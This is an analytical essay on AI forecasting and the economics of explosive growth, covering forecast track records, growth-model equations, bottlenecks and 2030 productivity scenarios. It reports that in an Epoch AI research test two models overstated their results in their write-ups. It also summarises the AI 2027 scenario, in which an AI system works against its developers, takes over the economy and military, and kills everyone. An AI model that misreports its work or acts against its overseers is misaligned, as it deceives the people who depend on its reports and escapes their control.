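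Critics think this is too generous. Many of the predictions are vague, and some are hedged with "may well", which makes them hard to get wrong. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss lowers Asimov's score from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke's from 47 to 40, and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. The three may also have stayed famous partly because their visions of the future aged well, which would make the sample less neutral than it looks. The result can also change with the scorer. The novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions*, graded twenty of Heinlein's predictions and found them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate".

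The objection about effort seems the most serious. Long reports and explicit probabilities help only if the numbers behind them come from real knowledge. A model with fifty pages of careful reasoning can still depend on one guess about how fast computers will improve. Arb's study doesn't test whether extra effort helps, because it has no group of more careful forecasters to compare with the three writers.

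Professional futurists haven't clearly done better. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) is one of the most respected works of its kind, and later assessors judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) concluded in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they were grossly overconfident, since he read them as being 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts. At 90 percent confidence, about 10 percent of the forecasts should have been wrong, but about 55 percent were.

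Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold technology forecasts, also has a mixed record. His 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil's predictions were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

### AI forecasts since 2025

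Past futurists often expected too much too soon, but shifting recent AI forecasts later to correct for this would have made them less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as developments they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

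| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
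| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the other forecasters, but his forecast for FrontierMath was still only about a third of the score it reached. He did not expect 97 percent until 2030. He gives two main reasons for his misses. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he read test scores on the wrong scale. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in half a year. Someone who thinks in percentage points expects 6 percent next. If the score instead keeps doubling every half year, it reaches 8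 percent next and 64 percent two and a half years after the first result, so a test that looked almost impossible is mostly solved.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize) until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

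AI stayed on its faster trend, which pushed most of the measures in the same direction, so these misses are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. Had the trend slowed in 2025, the superforecasters' predictions might now look accurate. Todd also thinks his median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

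Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people can badly underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how much society will change in the short run, which is consistent with the long delays before steam and electricity changed the economy. But predicting little change over 18 months was fairly safe, and its success is weak evidence about the next ten years.

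### AI 2027

A written scenario tries to show how one development leads to another, which a list of test scores can't do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. According to a summary in the newsletter Understanding AI, *AI 2027* argues that AI will soon reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve itself, and that science and the economy will speed up enormously.

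AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each describing what would most plausibly follow from the last, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process repeated. The scenario draws on trends in computing and AI performance, comments from more than a hundred people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do. These exercises can expose a step that sounds reasonable on paper but that no player in that role would take.

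The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The story splits in late 2027, when a Chinese rival is only months behind and OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best system is working against them.

- In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Its AI systems win people's trust, take over more and more of the economy and the military, and eventually kill everyone.
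- In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and becomes very rich, but a small committee holds enormous power.

The authors reached the race ending first and wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They didn't present the two endings as equally likely.

Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, which is understandable given the year in the title and a story told almost month by month. But 2027 was closer to the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates, by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were later. The gap can be large. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 50 percent later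 or never, with no later year above 10 percent. The most likely year is 2027, yet this person thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year.

So far, events have stayed fairly close to those in *AI 2027*. Todd reports that they have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

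If that pace held, events that the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. If it does so slightly less than the story assumes, later events could be delayed by much more than the record so far suggests, and if it does so more, they could happen sooner. The comparison also covers mainly the early part of the story, about better models and growing companies. The hardest things to predict come later: whether the staff would notice that their AI was working against them, and whether the people in charge would slow down with a rival close behind.

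## Why growth could explode, and what could hold it back

The later events of *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research, and Roodman's curve depends on a larger economy producing more ideas. Economists write such mechanisms as equations so they can see which assumptions produce an explosion. The case for explosive growth is that machines that can do people's work would let the economy build its own workforce, and machines that can do research would keep improving it. Growth could still stay ordinary if some essential work remained slow, or if too few people could afford what the machines made.

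### Labour as the limit on growth

A tailor with two sewing machines makes more clothes than a tailor with one, but not twice as many. The standard growth model treats a whole economy the same way. Suppose output equals *K*⁰·⁴ × *L*⁰·⁶, where *K* is capital (machines and buildings) and *L* is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by 32 percent. Doubling it again adds another 32 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles each time. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing, and lasting growth requires more workers or better technology.

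In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that labour is probably the only key input that can't readily grow in line with the economy. A country can double its factories in a couple of decades, but it can't choose to double its workforce. Better technology depends on labour too, because people have to invent it.

If machines could do everything workers do, output would be proportional to capital, and the growth rate would be:

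*g* = *s* × *q* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *q* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Growth no longer slows as capital builds up, but it isn't necessarily fast. If people reinvest a quarter of output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 3.3 percent a year. For the economy to grow 30 percent a year at the same rates of reinvestment and wear, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year.

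So growth depends heavily on how cheap the artificial workers are. A robot that costs $200,000 and does a job worth $60,000 a year produces 30 cents a year per dollar invested. An AI system that did the same job with $20,000 worth of chips would produce three dollars.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that with full automation but no new technology, physical output would double roughly every year. The estimate uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the maximum growth rate with today's production methods, but notes that the American economy couldn't grow that fast now because it has too many services and consumer goods, and too little mining and heavy manufacturing. Changing the mix would take several years.

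The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises such models because their growth stays constant only if machines can supply every input. If anything fixed remains necessary, such as land or ore, growth eventually fades. This is correct, but the fading can take a long time. Suppose fixed inputs account for 5 percent of production, so that output equals *K*⁰·⁹⁵, where *K* is capital. After capital has grown a thousandfold, each unit of it still produces 71 percent as much as at the start. The economy could become several hundred times larger before the fixed inputs slowed it much, though it would never become infinite.

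### When research speeds itself up

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek write that capital that does workers' jobs can "self-replicate", and that capital that does research can also "self-improve". Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a similar feedback loop that lasted until about 1880, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because an economy could turn extra output into AI systems that do research instead of more people.

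Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In terms of the yearly growth rate of technology, it is:

*g* = *c* × *L*ᵖ ÷ *A*ᶠ

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent *f* is above zero because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. Jones attributes continued growth to a rising population, which increased the number of researchers.

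Now let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do on a given stock of chips, *C*. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

*g* = *c* × *C*ᵖ × *A*ᵖ⁻ᶠ

Better software now speeds up progress by providing more researchers, but slows it down by using up easy ideas. If *p* is larger than *f*, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. If *p* is smaller, progress continues but keeps slowing. The table shows how much a modest difference matters when the first doubling takes one year.

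| *p* minus *f* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% less | 4.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 23% more | 30 years |

Nobody can observe *p* and *f* directly, but past growth gives an estimate of their ratio. When growth is steady, *p* divided by *f* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, the ratio would be 2, above the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the two growth rates, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort, and concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster.

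Even so, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at only about 50 percent. AI could also design better chips and help manufacture more of them. Forethought gives these feedback loops better odds, about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Both would take longer to start because they require building factories.

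*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops is greater than the drag from ideas getting harder to find, which can happen even if software research couldn't overcome that drag alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output.

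That result is striking because 5 percent is so little, but the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which is the hard part, and the strength of the economic loops is still a guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the acceleration condition empirically, with these loops included, as future work.

### Limits on the research loop

The historical ratio of software growth to research effort comes from years when the number of researchers rose steadily. It might not apply if automation multiplies that number a hundredfold in a short time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this problem. A thousand AI researchers can try a thousand ideas at once, but they can't run an experiment whose design depends on the result of an unfinished one. If the speed of progress rises with the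 square root of the number of researchers (*p* = 0.5), a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, and *p* could be lower still when the increase is sudden. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists returns to research outside steady growth as not yet measured.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on computing power or training data could slow software progress. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. More efficient software reduces the number of chips needed to run the researchers, but a large training experiment may still need as many as before.

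Philip Trammell raised a more general objection on the podcast Epoch After Hours, arguing that the debate relies too heavily on Jones's model. In that model, a lack of research inputs is all that keeps technology from advancing faster, so the model almost assumes that a huge supply of AI researchers would speed up progress.

Ord's own concern is what he calls generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop and produce an improved system. For growth to reach a true singularity, this time has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose that training and testing each new system takes three months, the shortest time possible, and that each system is twice as capable as the last. Capability then rises sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast but steady. Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without ever reaching infinity, a possibility that Jones's equation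 leaves out. He expects a period of accelerating progress to end once developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

For people living through it, a true singularity would probably feel little different from sixteenfold growth a year. A bigger question is how much extra efficiency would improve AI's abilities. In Jones's equation, *A* measures how much AI work the chips can do, so an explosion in *A* is, in Ord's words, a "labour explosion" and not necessarily an increase in intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power already grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips become 1.5 times better value, spending grows to 2.5 times as much and software becomes three times as efficient. They can't say whether AI's abilities will grow in proportion. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective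 computing power as the step before, tenfold growth produces only one step a year.

### What AI could do in research by late 2026

The equations assume that AI can replace human researchers completely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested an important part of this assumption by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent such methods.

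Other evidence from that autumn points the other way. In November OpenAI published the history of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

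These results are compatible. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still decide which ideas are worth trying. Faster progress at OpenAI could also come from its human researchers or bigger budgets, and METR's figure doesn't separate these causes. A self-sustaining loop would keep progress accelerating even if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing, and less than a year of faster progress at one company is too little to show that such a loop exists.

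I put more weight on the Epoch test for the narrow question of whether AI could run the loop alone, because it measured invention directly. In late 2026 the answer was no. But the test covered only one method and a few models, and METR's figure is a good reason not to assume the answer will stay the same for long.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

If AI does most research tasks but people still have to choose the questions, human judgment becomes a bottleneck. A whole economy can have similar bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones build on economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Under some conditions, growth in their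 model stays steady even when automation is nearly complete.

The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, more of one task can't make up for a lack of another, just as extra wheels on a car are useless without an engine. At 0.5, doing more of one task helps a little with a shortage of another.

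Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, a fixed number of workers spread evenly over them, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is one divided by the average of one over each task's output. Suppose each task's output starts at 1, so total output does too. Then let a share *b* of the tasks become free and unlimited.

1. The free tasks now add nothing to the average, because one divided by a limitless output is zero.
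2. Their workers move to the remaining tasks, a share 1 − *b* of the total. Each remaining task gets more workers and produces 1 ÷ (1 − *b*).
3. One divided by that output is 1 − *b*. Only a share 1 − *b* of tasks adds to the average, so the average is (1 − *b*)².
4. Total output is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − *b*)².

For other elasticities below 1, the exponent changes from 2 to 1 ÷ (1 − elasticity).

| Share of tasks that become free | Output at elasticity 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
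|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 5.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

Both sides of the debate can find support in this table. In the middle column, if half of all work becomes free and unlimited, people are only four times richer. Automating 90 percent makes them a hundred times richer, even though the last tenth is still a bottleneck. The result depends heavily on the last few tasks and on the elasticity, which nobody knows with much precision for an economy this different from today's.

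The example leaves out several limits on output. Real AI uses chips and electricity, so no task becomes completely free. Workers can't change occupation instantly, and an accountant who loses their job may not make a good nurse. If no workers changed occupation, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would only double if half the tasks became free, and rise tenfold if 90 percent did. The tasks that are easiest to automate may also not be the most important ones. But the example also leaves out reinvestment and new technology, which would both increase output.

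It also gives a level of output rather than a growth rate. A fourfold increase means growth of about 7 percent a year if it takes 20 years, and under 3 percent if it takes 50. Once automation stops, growth falls back to the pace the remaining human tasks allow.

Two recent models give very different estimates of how quickly the gains would come. GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI development and the economy, allows for heavy reinvestment. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, under GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year with just 30 percent of tasks automated, while growth above 30 percent a year requires closer to 50 to 70 percent. Epoch's researchers were surprised that the effects were so large so early.

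Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the historical record and find that past automation raised growth mainly by moving tasks to machines that kept improving. For a given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At a 3-point gap, a machine that only matches a worker at first is about twice as productive after 24 years. These gains are slow, and in their model the tasks people still do are weak links that limit total output. AI has been improving much faster than the machines in their data, which is a reason to expect quicker gains, but the weak links would still limit output.

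### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

People at AI companies often predict growth far faster than any rich country has recorded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) considers such rates extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

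The two economists describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a textbook growth model with reasonable-looking numbers can produce an economic explosion. But they object that the models implicitly make five assumptions, all of which would have to hold.

The models assume that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. History supports Moll and Imas here, since factories took a long time to reorganise around electric motors. The best reply is that AI capable of any office job could also design and run the machines for physical work, which is how AI Frontiers gets its yearly doubling. New firms could also be built around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. But a fully automated economy still needs mines, power stations and permits, and changing the mix of industries would alone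 take several years, a good part of Moll and Imas's 10 to 15.

Explosive growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. They might instead spend their extra income on messy jobs that resist automation, on scarce land, or on "relational" goods, which people value because another person provides them. That would slow GDP growth, which is roughly an average of growth across goods, weighted by spending on each. If automated goods grow 30 percent a year and everything else grows 1 percent, GDP grows 15.5 percent when people spend half their money on automated goods, but only 3.9 percent when they spend a tenth.

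Davidson and colleagues partly answer this. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. That answer covers messy jobs that AI will eventually learn, but not live concerts or houses by the sea. I think the hardest part of Moll and Imas's case to answer is how much people would spend on such things if they were ten times richer, because technical progress can't settle it.

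Someone also has to buy the output, and firms have to expect this before they invest. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, shows how this could fail. As automation spreads, investment takes up a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one. The consumer market may then be too small to make further AI innovation profitable. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes a scenario in which firms expect this and decide that automating the next task isn't worth the cost, so productivity stalls even though the technology works. In the BIS simulation, two types of household spend different shares of any extra income, so demand depends on who receives the gains.

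*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, illustrates the problem of weak demand with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. The owners of the nets and ladders eat ten of each a day and want no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to harvesting coconuts, fish gets cheaper, and everyone may be better off. If machines then took over the coconuts too, the workers would have no wages to spend and the owners would not want any more food. This could slow growth, but according to the essay, it probably would not make the economy shrink.

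There are two good replies to this argument. Real owners want more than fish and coconuts, and some of what they want, such as longer lives or space travel, is very expensive. Governments could also tax owners and give the money to people who would spend it. Whether demand limits growth therefore depends partly on political choices, so the bottleneck is avoidable but hard to predict.

So far, AI has been adding to demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent. These figures leave out any gain in productivity, which Furman thinks is beginning to appear but is still small and debatable. The current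 boost is also fragile, since about half of it would disappear if AI shares lost their gains.

Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. One reason to think so is that defenders can use AI too. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. A single attack would also have a limited effect on long-run growth. If an economy that would have grown 15 percent loses 5 percent of its output to an attack, it still grows about 9 percent that year. Repeated attacks would be worse, particularly if they made hospitals and banks afraid to connect AI to their systems, because that would slow automation everywhere.

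The last assumption is that AI automates research and sets off explosive technological growth. The evidence from autumn 2026 doesn't settle whether this will happen, but double-digit growth may not require it. AI Frontiers estimates that physical output could double every year with no new technology. If that is even roughly right, automation and reinvestment could be enough to produce double-digit growth.

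That weakens the claim that all five assumptions must hold. The assumptions also aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably automate other work faster too and leave fewer bottlenecks. This makes the chance of all five holding higher than multiplying their separate chances suggests. If each had a 70 percent chance, for example, the chance of all five would be 17 percent if they were independent, and higher if they were linked in this way. Still, the demand problem could get worse as automation gets faster, and no technical breakthrough would remove it.

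Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. That could explain why insiders expect so much, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Odds and a bet

Moll and Imas think a much more reasonable baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which would double output in about 15 years. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They also note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

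Erdil and Besiroglu see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Moll and Imas are mostly discussing an earlier period and decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so a person could consistently think that growth above 30 percent a year is very unlikely before 2040 and as likely as not by 2100.

Moll has also put money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if American real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Ho staked $200,000 against $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

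At these four-to-one odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. That figure comes from only five people, so it isn't a market estimate. The fast-growth side may also want better odds than its beliefs imply, because money would be worth less to the winners if everyone had suddenly become much richer. MacAskill partly avoids that problem, because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

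The bet also leaves a wide gap between the two sides' positions. Growth of 12 percent a year from 2027 through 2033 would more than double American output per person and refute Moll and Imas's essay, but Moll would still collect his $10,000.

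## From assumptions about tasks to forecasts for 2030

To forecast AI's economic effect in a particular year, economists usually start with the tasks that make up jobs. A nurse, for example, draws blood, records vital signs and orders supplies, and AI can help with some of these tasks but not others. The economist estimates how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how often people will use it for that work, and how much it will save each time, then multiplies the three estimates. The forecast is only as good as these estimates, but people who disagree about it can identify which estimate they disagree on.

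### One formula, two answers

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. If flour makes up a tenth of a bakery's costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2 percent. The same arithmetic works for a country as long as the changes are fairly small. For AI, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is:

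*TFP gain* = *share of tasks AI could affect* × *share of those where using it pays* × *labour cost saved* × *labour share*

The last term is there because AI saves labour costs, which are only part of the cost of producing anything.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this formula to estimate what AI would add over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into it and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both sets of inputs:

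| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where using it pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply.

Acemoglu's 20 percent matches the result of a study of which tasks a language model could speed up significantly. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which counts far more work as exposed. For the second input, both papers start from research on computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the relevant tasks at current prices. Acemoglu kept that figure, while Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing gets 22 percent cheaper every year, which raises the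 share to about 50 percent within a decade.

The savings estimates come from experiments with office workers, and the choices about which results to use seem almost trivial. Customer-service staff with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent after a few months. Acemoglu's 27 percent averages the 14 percent gain with a 40 percent gain that another study found for analysts. Aghion and Bunel used the 25 percent gain instead and added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was so narrow.

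Acemoglu's second input is the hardest to defend because it amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper in ten years. It is much less clear which exposure figure is right. Both papers rely on experiments published by 2023, when AI mostly suggested replies and drafts, so they may understate the savings from a system that completes a day's programming on its own.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if its effect matched that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000. They expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

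### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds the task method into a model of the whole American economy, including wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper in September 2026, but outside economists including Acemoglu and Moll commented on a draft.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only these. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, does work that AI doesn't touch directly. The three scenarios use these inputs for 2030:

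| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Ease of finding work in the other group | Normal | About half | About a quarter |

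Multiplying the first two rows gives 4, 12 and 30 percent as the share of all work done with AI. The model's figure for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent, because AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those. That starting point is a rough guess on the low side. It relies partly on how people use Anthropic's own AI, Claude, and counts assistance at half weight.

The results are for January 2030, and growth is for the year up to then.

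| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
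| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the substantial scenario, the basic formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the productivity gain.) GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because automation makes investment more profitable, and the economy ends up with 14 percent more capital. The extra capital accounts for roughly five of the 8.3 points.

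TFP is therefore a fairer basis for comparison with the older estimates. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the scenarios add 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 is higher than the figure for the substantial scenario and about a third of the figure for the extreme one.

Each scenario combines an assumption about how good AI gets with one about how hard it is on workers, but the two could vary independently. Less capable AI could therefore leave workers worse off than more capable AI. In one variation, AI is only as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one and capital is scarce. GDP still rises 7.2 percent, yet workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its old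 level would then use up 84 percent of the gain.

### Why wages split

In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of what cognitive workers did in 2025, so employers need fewer of them. Cheaper cognitive work also raises demand for the work that goes with it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives an example from construction: if AI speeds up designs and permits, builders can start more projects and need more people on site. An office worker who loses a job can't quickly become an electrician, so there is a surplus of cognitive workers and a shortage of workers in these other jobs. In the model's long run, workers finish changing occupations and the two groups' wages become equal again, usually at a higher level than without AI.

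Whether AI mainly lowers cognitive workers' pay or puts them out of work depends on how quickly employers adjust pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the level that would keep everyone employed closes each year. If pay in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, cognitive workers' wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If half the gap took seven years to close, their wages would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

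The average wage depends on how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises, which is even less certain. With the model's standard value for this response, average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. With a third of that value, it is 9.2 percent lower, because chips and buildings stay scarce and their owners can charge more for them. With unlimited capital, it is 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high value on the grounds that data centres take only a year or two to build and attract money worldwide. That choice is reasonable, but the claim that average wages rise depends on it.

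Even with the standard value, workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario. They receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which is nearly the same amount as 60 percent of the economy without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out any rapid advance in robots, which is its biggest omission for manual workers and the main reason it stops at 2030. Better robots would raise GDP above the model's forecast. They would also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into, so the 34 percent raise outside cognitive work could shrink or disappear.

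The model also can't produce a slump in demand when laid-off workers cut their spending. This makes unemployment look too low and GDP too high, especially in the extreme scenario. The spending boost from building data centres is missing too. It would lower unemployment and raise GDP, at least while construction lasts.

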